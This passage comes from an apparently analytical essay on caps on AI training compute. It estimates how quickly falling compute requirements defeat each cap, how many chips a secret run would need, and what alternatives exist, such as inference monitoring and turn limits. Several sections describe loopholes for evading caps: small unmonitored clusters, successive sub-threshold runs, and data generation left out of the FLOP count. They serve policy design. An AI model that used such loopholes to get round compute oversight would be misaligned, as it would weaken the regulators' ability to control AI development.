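The close match is partly luck. Over one year, the first method's cap is a third of the second's, while over four years, the second's is a twelfth of the first's. Another rough check supports a combined rate of about tenfold a year. Anthropic's safety policy once put post-training progress at threefold a year, which Epoch AI describes as an informal estimate without stated reasons. Multiplying that by threefold yearly progress in pre-training gives ninefold.

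Some elicitation gains remain even with a rate of 10, because people can improve a model after its developer finishes training it. METR's techniques gave a gain of about a factor of two for GPT-4, and repeated attempts can give more when there is a reliable way to check the results. With a factor of 2 for these gains, the two-year cap is about 8 × 10^22, so the main case's 1.6 × 10^22 is cautious.

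o3's time horizon is twenty times as long as GPT-4o's. If o3 started from GPT-4o's base model, as SemiAnalysis reported, this is a reason not to set the elicitation factor too low. It would also be evidence against the view of Heim and Koessler, who doubted that post-training could improve a model more than several generations of scaling would.

### Allowing for uncertainty

A regulator who uses the best guess for every factor has about an even chance of setting the cap too high. To be 90 percent confident, the regulator needs to know how the uncertainties combine. Each factor could be wrong by a multiple, so it makes sense to treat its logarithm as following a bell curve, which makes the factor log-normal. When independent factors multiply, the middle values of their logarithms add, and so do the variances:

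σ² = σ_E² + σ_G² + (t × σ_r)²

Each σ is a standard deviation in orders of magnitude. The uncertainty in the rate is multiplied by t because a rate that is too low in the first year is assumed to be too low in the second as well.

The inputs for a rate of 10 are:

- For the onset estimate, σ_E is about 0.4, which roughly fits both Epoch AI's average error of 2.2 and the upper limit of 5. The middle value of E is now 1, since the true figure could as easily be higher as lower.
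- For elicitation, σ_G is 0.29, on the assumption that there is a 90 percent chance that G lies between about 3 and 30.
- For the catch-up rate, σ_r is 0.55, from Ho's 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

Over two years, the combined standard deviation is 1.2 orders of magnitude. The middle estimate of the margin is 3 orders of magnitude, one for elicitation and two for catch-up. Reaching 90 percent confidence adds 1.28 × 1.2 ≈ 1.5, for a total of about 4.5. That is a factor of about 34,000, which lowers the cap to roughly 10^21 FLOP.

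| Catch-up rate | Interval used for the rate | Cap at 50% confidence | Cap at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) | 4 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^22 |
| 10 | 2–50 (80%) | 4 × 10^22 | 1 × 10^21 |
| 20 | 2–200 (80%) | 9 × 10^21 | 7 × 10^19 |

Removing the elicitation factor to avoid double counting raises the 90 percent cap at a rate of 10 to about 1.2 × 10^22.

More than four-fifths of the variance comes from the catch-up rate. If Anthropic published the exact training compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the required margin would shrink only from about 34,000 to 28,000. Better measurements of how fast requirements fall would help far more. The intervals are also uncertain, since Ho's is a personal judgment that he says might change from day to day.

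A cap of 10^21 would be very hard to enforce, because the sixteen H100 chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could reach it in less than a day. A regulator who wants 90 percent confidence that a cap will hold for two years therefore needs either much closer control of small computers or some way to slow the fall in compute requirements.

### Starting from a different agent

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took similar amounts of compute to train but came out at different times, so the choice of first agent matters once the calculation includes the catch-up rate. The table uses a rate of 10. The fourth column applies the main case's full margin for two years from each model's release. The last column gives the compute needed to match the same model in October 2026, with no other allowance.

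| First useful agent | Released | Training FLOP | Two-year cap | Needed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^21 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 1 × 10^23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 7 × 10^23 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^24 |

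The two-year caps differ by at most a factor of seven. The values in the last column span three orders of magnitude, because dating the first useful agent a year later changes the value by a factor of ten. A regulator who counts GPT-4 as the first useful agent would therefore need a far lower cap today than one who counts Claude Opus 4 as the first.

Qwen3-Coder-Next, from February 2026, probably took between 3 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP to train, which fits the last column's figures for the two Claude Sonnet models fairly well. A rate of 3 would put the requirement for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance at 4 × 10^24 FLOP in October 2026, which is clearly too high for coding. The column's figure for Claude Opus 4 is also too high, because Qwen3-Coder-Next matched that model's benchmark score with much less compute, though it did not necessarily match its general competence.

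### How long each proposed cap holds

The formula also works in reverse. For a cap that someone has already proposed, its life is:

t = log (onset compute ÷ (E × G × cap)) ÷ log r

The table starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and sets both E and G to 1. It includes 10^23 for comparison, although the only prohibition proposed at that level covers post-training alone.

| Cap (FLOP) | Rate of 3 | Rate of 10 | Rate of 20 |
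|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 5.4 years, to March 2030 | 2.6 years, to May 2027 | 2.0 years, to October 2026 |
| 10^24 | 3.3 years, to January 2028 | 1.6 years, to May 2026 | 1.2 years, to January 2026 |
| 10^25 | 1.2 years, to December 2025 | 0.6 years, to May 2025 | 0.4 years, to March 2025 |
| 10^26 and 10^27 | None | None | None |

A cap of 10^26 or more has no life to calculate, because the first agents took less than that.

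The next table compares the formula's results with the dates when a model trained with less compute than each cap first passed each SWE-bench test. The 70 percent row starts from Claude Sonnet 4, whose compute estimate of 5 × 10^25 is speculative.

| Test and starting model | Cap | Months at a rate of 3 | At 10 | At 20 | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, GPT-4o | 10^25 | 15 | 7 | 5 | 8 in fixed stages, 12 as an agent |
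| 33%, GPT-4o | 10^24 | 40 | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10^25 | 14 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10^24 | 39 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| 70%, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10^25 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 70%, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10^24 | 43 | 20 | 16 | 9 |

For the 10^25 cap, a rate of 10 gives about the right answer. For the 10^24 cap, agents arrived sooner than even a rate of 20 implies, and the true dates could be earlier still, since closed models whose training compute is unknown may have qualified. At a rate of 10, adding the tenfold elicitation factor would reduce the time the 10^24 cap holds to seven or eight months, which is much closer to what happened. The same factor would mean that the 10^25 cap never held. This is possible because Claude 3.5 Haiku may have been a useful agent below 10^25 from the beginning.

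No single rate fits both caps because progress came in jumps. One small Qwen model, which Alibaba built specifically for coding, passed the 50 percent test below both caps at once. The formula spreads such a jump evenly over the years. Rates taken from two models released close together can be very misleading. According to Epoch AI's review, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, a year. When Ho and colleagues traced individual capability levels, they got rates from 2 to 400.

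For computer use, the cap seems to have held longer than the formula predicts. At a rate of 10, the formula implies that by May 2026 an agent matching the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a desktop should have needed less than 10^24 FLOP. EvoCUA-8B beat that model's OSWorld score, but it took more than 10^24 FLOP to train and failed on most unfamiliar tasks. More than two years after the onset, there is still no good evidence of a generally useful computer-use agent below that cap. The same cap can therefore fail much earlier for one kind of agent than for another.

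Nobody is known to have trained an agent that passes these tests with less than 10^23 FLOP. But the lowest estimate for Qwen3-Coder-Next is only about three times that, and if the compute required falls tenfold a year, a threefold gap closes in under six months. If the model's later training brought its total close to 10^24 FLOP, the gap would take about a year to close. Either estimate is consistent with a cap of 10^23 FLOP failing by 2027.

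These periods are short compared with what some advocates want. The cap of 10^24 gives a 36-fold margin over coding agents, and for that margin to last 20 years, compute requirements could fall by no more than a factor of 1.2 a year. Barnett finds that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, so such a low rate is implausible unless governments also restrict research.

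### Limits on enforcement

As the compute needed to train a model falls, inspectors have to find smaller groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needs 10,000 H100s in 2022 but only about 1,000 two years later, if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, the model would need 100 after two years. Sixteen H100s would be enough for a training run of the same length after 5.9 years at the slower rate and after 2.8 years at the faster rate.

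A treaty may also break down before its cap stops working. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, and their total compute doubles every six months. If the rival cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability. If it starts cheating after two years, it needs less than six months. As the warning time shrinks, deterring a secret breakout takes more inspection, and eventually the inspection costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

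In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost leaves the countries with no reason to join at all. The inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration, and Gan models a complete pause in frontier development, not a compute cap. The same mechanism would apply under a cap if countries kept building data centers. Limiting the supply of chips could prevent this, but lowering the cap would not.

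### Fixed, falling and revisable caps

A fixed cap has to be low enough on its first day to work on its last. It therefore forbids the most at the beginning, when even a much higher cap would have kept agents out of reach. The capability scale from Ho and colleagues gives a rough idea of the cost. On that scale, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, and the Llama models gained 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. If a cap is M times below the compute needed for a useful agent, the best model it allows falls short of that agent by:

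lost capability = 0.168 × ln M

The table applies this to three versions of a two-year cap with a rate of 10, an error allowance of 2.2 and no separate elicitation factor. Losses are percentages of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

| Rule | Cap (FLOP) | Loss at the start of each period | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for two years | 1.6 × 10^23 | 86% | 49% |
| Reduced once a year | 1.6 × 10^24, then 1.6 × 10^23 | 49% | 31% |
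| Reduced every quarter | From 9 × 10^24 down to 1.6 × 10^23 | 22% | 17% |

All three rules end at the same level. The quarterly schedule gives up about a third as much compute on average because each step has to allow for only three months of progress. The percentages depend on the uncertain Llama slope, but a different slope would change them all in proportion.

A falling cap doesn't necessarily make legal tools worse. Better methods also reduce the compute needed to train translation or medical models, and if that compute falls as fast as the cap, the best legal tools stay about as good. But the rates differ. If the cap follows the thirtyfold yearly fall in compute requirements for coding while requirements for other tools fall tenfold, the cap shrinks by a factor of three each year relative to what those tools need. People could still use models that were legal when developers trained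 them.

A schedule also commits the regulator to a guess about how fast the compute needed for a coding agent will fall. Suppose the cap falls tenfold a year and the compute needed falls thirtyfold. The error allowance of 2.2 would run out in about nine months, and after that the cap would no longer prevent the training of coding agents, even if it fell on schedule. If the compute needed instead falls threefold a year, after two years the cap would be 11 times lower than necessary.

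Heim and Koessler also describe thresholds that move automatically with the largest training run, for example by staying one order of magnitude below it. Such a threshold can suit a reporting rule, because a fixed one would cover more and more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 released models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP and between 45 and 148 will have exceeded 10^26. But a cap meant to prevent agents needs to fall as the compute needed for an agent falls, and this one would rise with the largest runs. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year while the compute needed for an agent falls tenfold, the ratio of the cap to the compute needed grows 50-fold every year.

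If regulators revise the cap based on test results, they don't have to guess how fast the compute needed for a given capability will fall. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators test models on a broad set of capabilities and adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given level with less compute than before. An expert panel would review the limits regularly. The proposal still includes a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

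The small coding models show why the margin would matter. Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B passed the 50 percent test only with a scaffold that researchers described in 2026. A regulator who tested with mini-SWE-agent and waited for a score of 50 percent would have taken no action when the model came out in July 2025. By the time someone published the better score, anyone could have downloaded the model. A lower cap can stop its successors, but *The Closing Window* rates both algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

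So the trigger has to be well below the level of competence the regulator wants to prevent, and the response has to be fast. At a rate of 10, a revision that takes three months requires an extra factor of 1.8 in the margin. If the revision takes a year of legislation, the factor is 10, and most of the advantage over an annual schedule disappears. Heim and Koessler recommend reviewing a threshold at least every couple of months.

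The draft by Scher and colleagues has a faster procedure than most for changing a threshold. The head of its technical body could make a change immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would decide by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, so either country could let an emergency reduction expire. The technical body would also monitor and evaluate models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which would give it some warning before an agent appeared far below the cap.

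A regulator who can revise the cap can also allow tools that a schedule would forbid, by leaving the cap where it is or raising it if there is no progress toward agents. Exceptions, like the draft's exceptions for medical technology, can allow more. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so requests for exceptions could be frequent. For each request, the regulator would have to judge what the model is for, which a compute cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

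For a tool-only policy, the most defensible design combines the two approaches. The cap would fall every quarter by default, by a factor of about 10 a year, and regulators would cut it further immediately if a small model did unexpectedly well in tests. The scheduled cuts would continue even if regulators were slow or deadlocked, and the extra cuts would help if the scheduled rate proved too low. Regulators could agree to slow the schedule if tests kept showing a wide gap. Under a fixed cap, they would instead need agreement to tighten it.

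## What a cap can still prevent once capable agents exist

A cap adopted now would apply only to new training runs, even if it fell every quarter. Companies already sell the kind of agent that a tool-only policy aims to prevent, and anyone can download some of the best ones.

### Models that people have already downloaded

In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the 2.8 trillion trained parameters that let anyone with enough hardware run or modify the model (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that it matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released 64 days before K3.1 Pro, on a general capability index. If governments had stopped all training on December 3, the public would still have had a model whose score the best closed models first reached 93 days before that date.

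The gap may be wider in practice. On Agent Arena, which ranks agents on real users' sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but 13th overall (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

Nobody can take back published weights. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. But rivals could see that a ship had been scrapped, while nobody can check that every copy of a downloaded model has been deleted. MIRI's draft therefore lets people keep using older models and relies on its 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training to prevent large modifications to them.

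That limit allows substantial changes. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so by the 6ND formula 10^23 FLOP would cover training on 160 billion tokens, nearly eight times as many as CoderForge used. The limit might not cover another general upgrade like the one that produced K3.1 Pro, which is an older model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training, according to the announcement on Moonshot's Kimi website. The extra training brought it to 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. Moonshot gives no FLOP figure for that training, but Cursor's further training of an earlier Kimi model used about a hundred times the draft's limit.

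The draft applies the limit to each training run without specifying how to count successive runs on the same model. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval from inspectors, who could refuse a suspicious series but would not see smaller runs. Sixteen unmonitored H100 chips could finish a run of nearly 10^22 FLOP every week and reach a total of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days.

Existing models can also generate training data for new ones. The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters. Generating data doesn't adjust any parameters, so the compute used for it apparently wouldn't count toward the new model's limit. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, developers would have to hand over their training data, and regulators could reject data that came from a larger model if they recognized it.

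### The smallest cap that inspectors could enforce

A lower cap takes fewer chips to break. MIRI gives 730 days as the time 16 H100s need to perform 10^24 FLOP, which is about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day. The table uses that speed to show how many chips someone would need to reach each cap within 90 days. The last two rows are caps from the earlier calculation, set to last two years at a catch-up rate of 10, one for the main case and one for 90 percent confidence.

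| Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 13,000 | 200 years |
| 10^25 | 1,300 | 20 years |
| 10^24 | 130 | 2 years |
| 10^23 | 13 | 73 days |
| 1.6 × 10^22 | 2 | 12 days |
| 10^21 | Less than 1 | 18 hours |

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. If they are right, inspectors could probably detect a secret three-month run that broke a cap of 10^26, might miss one that broke a cap of 10^25, and would struggle to detect one that broke a cap of 10^24. The two calculated caps are far lower than any cap inspectors could enforce.

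The draft's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab, according to MIRI's *Summary*. MIRI already doubts that inspectors could reliably monitor clusters that small. A cap of 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP would require them to watch pairs of chips, and a cap of 10^21 would require them to watch home computers. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so a PC with enough memory could perform 10^21 FLOP in five weeks to four months.

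Arms control treaties have sometimes left out what inspectors couldn't detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed underground nuclear tests for this reason, as Scher and colleagues point out. Under a tool-only policy, governments could likewise settle for a cap of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but developers can already train good coding agents with less compute than that.

A cap could still have an effect even if some people evaded it. Large companies would probably obey, because their auditors and employees might report a violation. Someone who trained an agent in secret could not easily sell it. Partial compliance might satisfy a government that wants fewer agents in offices, but MIRI's purpose would fail if a single hidden project succeeded.

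### Barnett's closing window

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. He has in mind a regime like MIRI's draft. He reasons that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so governments can prevent the training of a dangerous model much more easily than they can stop people from using one.

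Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because training leaves copies on many chips and no developer could prove to a rival country that all of them were gone. Better algorithms would also keep lowering the compute needed to train another such model, perhaps until one consumer graphics chip was enough. Barnett expects no reliable warning before it is too late, so he wants governments to start tracking chips now and to keep chip production concentrated.

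The difference between training and inference already limits what governments can do about agents. Qwen 3.8 27B, which solved 86 percent of SWE-bench Verified, takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and fits on a single H100. K3.1 Pro needs about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, slightly more than the 1.28 terabytes on sixteen H100s. But MIRI's draft measures clusters by speed, and sixteen H200s are about as fast as sixteen H100s and hold almost 2.3 terabytes, enough for K3.1 Pro. Barnett suggests a memory limit for unmonitored clusters as a defense against training spread across many small sites. The limit would also make the largest open models harder to run in secret.

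His regime allows inference on existing models because he assumes they are not catastrophically dangerous. That assumption is weaker than in 2025, because his definition of a dangerous model includes any that can substantially help develop a more dangerous successor. If the models that METR thinks sped up Anthropic's research meet that definition, governments already need to monitor inference. K3.1 Pro has the same index score as the model Anthropic had released in early September, though a general index may not measure skill at AI research.

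Barnett cites catch-up rates of 3 to 60 a year, which give very different dates for when people could train a capable coding agent at home. Qwen3-Coder-Next, released in February 2026, took at least about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A home computer can perform roughly 10^21 FLOP in three months, about 300 times less. People could train an equally good agent at home by mid-2027 at a rate of 60, in 2028 at a rate of 10, and in 2031 at a rate of 3. These dates assume that the computer has enough memory and that larger models remain available as teachers.

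The history of coding agents gives some reason to expect warning. GPT-4o solved 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI introduced the benchmark in August 2024, and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49 percent that October, months before any model reached a one-hour time horizon. Anyone following the benchmark could have seen more useful agents coming. But dangerous abilities are harder to test, and Barnett notes that benchmarks often miss important ones.

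A training compute cap can no longer enforce a tool-only policy, because useful agents already exist, their weights are public, and small clusters can run them. A new cap could only prevent better agents than these.

### Longer tasks and more reliable agents

The best public models have a time horizon of about 27 hours. It would have to become 6.2 times as long to reach one month of work, which Kwa and colleagues use as a marker for possible catastrophic ability. If methods stayed the same, this would take about 58 times today's training compute, based on the relationship between training compute and time horizon that Whitfill and colleagues measured.

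Suppose the best public agents took about 10^26 FLOP to train. The table shows how long it would take for better methods to make up the difference between that figure and each of two caps.

| Cap (FLOP) | Horizon that new models have to reach | At a rate of 3 | At a rate of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | One month | 3.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 10^24 | 27 hours, as now | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 10^24 | One month | 7.9 years | 3.8 years |

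If time horizons instead keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will be able to do month-long tasks in less than ten months. So a cap of 10^24 FLOP could delay such agents by about three years or more, even though it can no longer stop people from building coding agents.

These delays are rough estimates because they extend a slope measured on older models. They may be too short, because the catch-up rates come from developers matching existing models, often by training on those models' outputs, and no existing model has a one-month horizon. They may instead be too long, because developers could keep improving today's large models within the post-training limit and could use existing agents to find better methods faster.

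Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give a reason to expect less from a cap. They use a formula in which a model's prediction error, L, depends on its training compute, C:

L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP has an error of 1.90, and one trained with 10^26 has an error of 1.80, so a hundred times the compute reduces the error by only about 5 percent. No amount of compute can reduce it below 1.7. In Gundlach and colleagues' model, a developer whose budget stays at $1,000 falls further behind the leaders for about three years after $1,000 was a state-of-the-art budget, then starts to catch up as chips and algorithms improve for everyone. They conclude that restricting compute may not keep frontier abilities from becoming common.

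But small differences add up over a long task. If one agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 98 percent, the first finishes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time and the second 13 percent. Gundlach and colleagues find that large developers keep their advantage longer on tasks that require several correct answers. They are also unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which developers now use heavily to train agents. Their argument is therefore weaker against a cap meant to prevent long-horizon agents than against one meant to prevent better chatbots.

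A cap can still prevent more with superhuman agents than with less capable ones, because nobody has published the weights of a superhuman agent. The compute needed to train one is also unknown.

### Regulating something other than training compute

Many critics of compute thresholds would regulate how companies run their models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, US and UK thresholds ignore inference. It reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that major providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. Cloud companies could also check customers' identities and keep records, as banks do, although they would have to handle huge numbers of small requests and protect users' privacy. Ansari's mechanisms depend on cooperation from the company that runs the model, and he judges none adequate against a highly capable state.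 Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards inside a model.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences up to a certain length carry very low risk, regulators could allow sequences one step longer. A limit on steps fits a tool-only policy much better than a FLOP count does, because a translation tool needs one step and a coding agent needs dozens.

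A limit on turns would have to be strict, because Devstral-Small beat GPT-4o's score on SWE-bench Verified with only 30 turns. An agent can also get around the limit by writing one long script that performs many operations, or by saving notes and starting again. Osogami raises a similar problem with limits on inference compute, since one run can reuse the results of another.

A rule about training data could also separate agents from tools. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker et al., 2024) argues that small models can match large ones when they learn from sufficiently specific data. In one of its examples, a model that outlines objects in images beat another with about 18 times as many parameters. Regulators could restrict training on recorded agent sessions, which made Qwen3-32B a better coding agent, without restricting training on translated sentences. But a developer with an existing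 teacher model can make new sessions cheaply, as the $2,000 version of SERA shows.

The most direct alternative is to measure capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds to decide when they need stronger safeguards, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes auditing general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This moving threshold works for audits but not for a ban on agents, because the ban would stop covering today's agents once they were more than a year behind.

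Al Ramiah and colleagues defend compute as the main trigger because tests miss failures that nobody thought to look for, while a compute limit lets regulators step in early. They also value compute as an objective measure, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, US and UK all rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Capability tests have a clear advantage for models that already exist, because regulators can test a finished model without knowing how much compute went into it.

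Rules on deployment, autonomy or capability would not stop someone from running a downloaded agent on their own chips, but they could restrict the companies that sell agents to everyone else. A cap on new training would let those companies keep selling the agents they already have.
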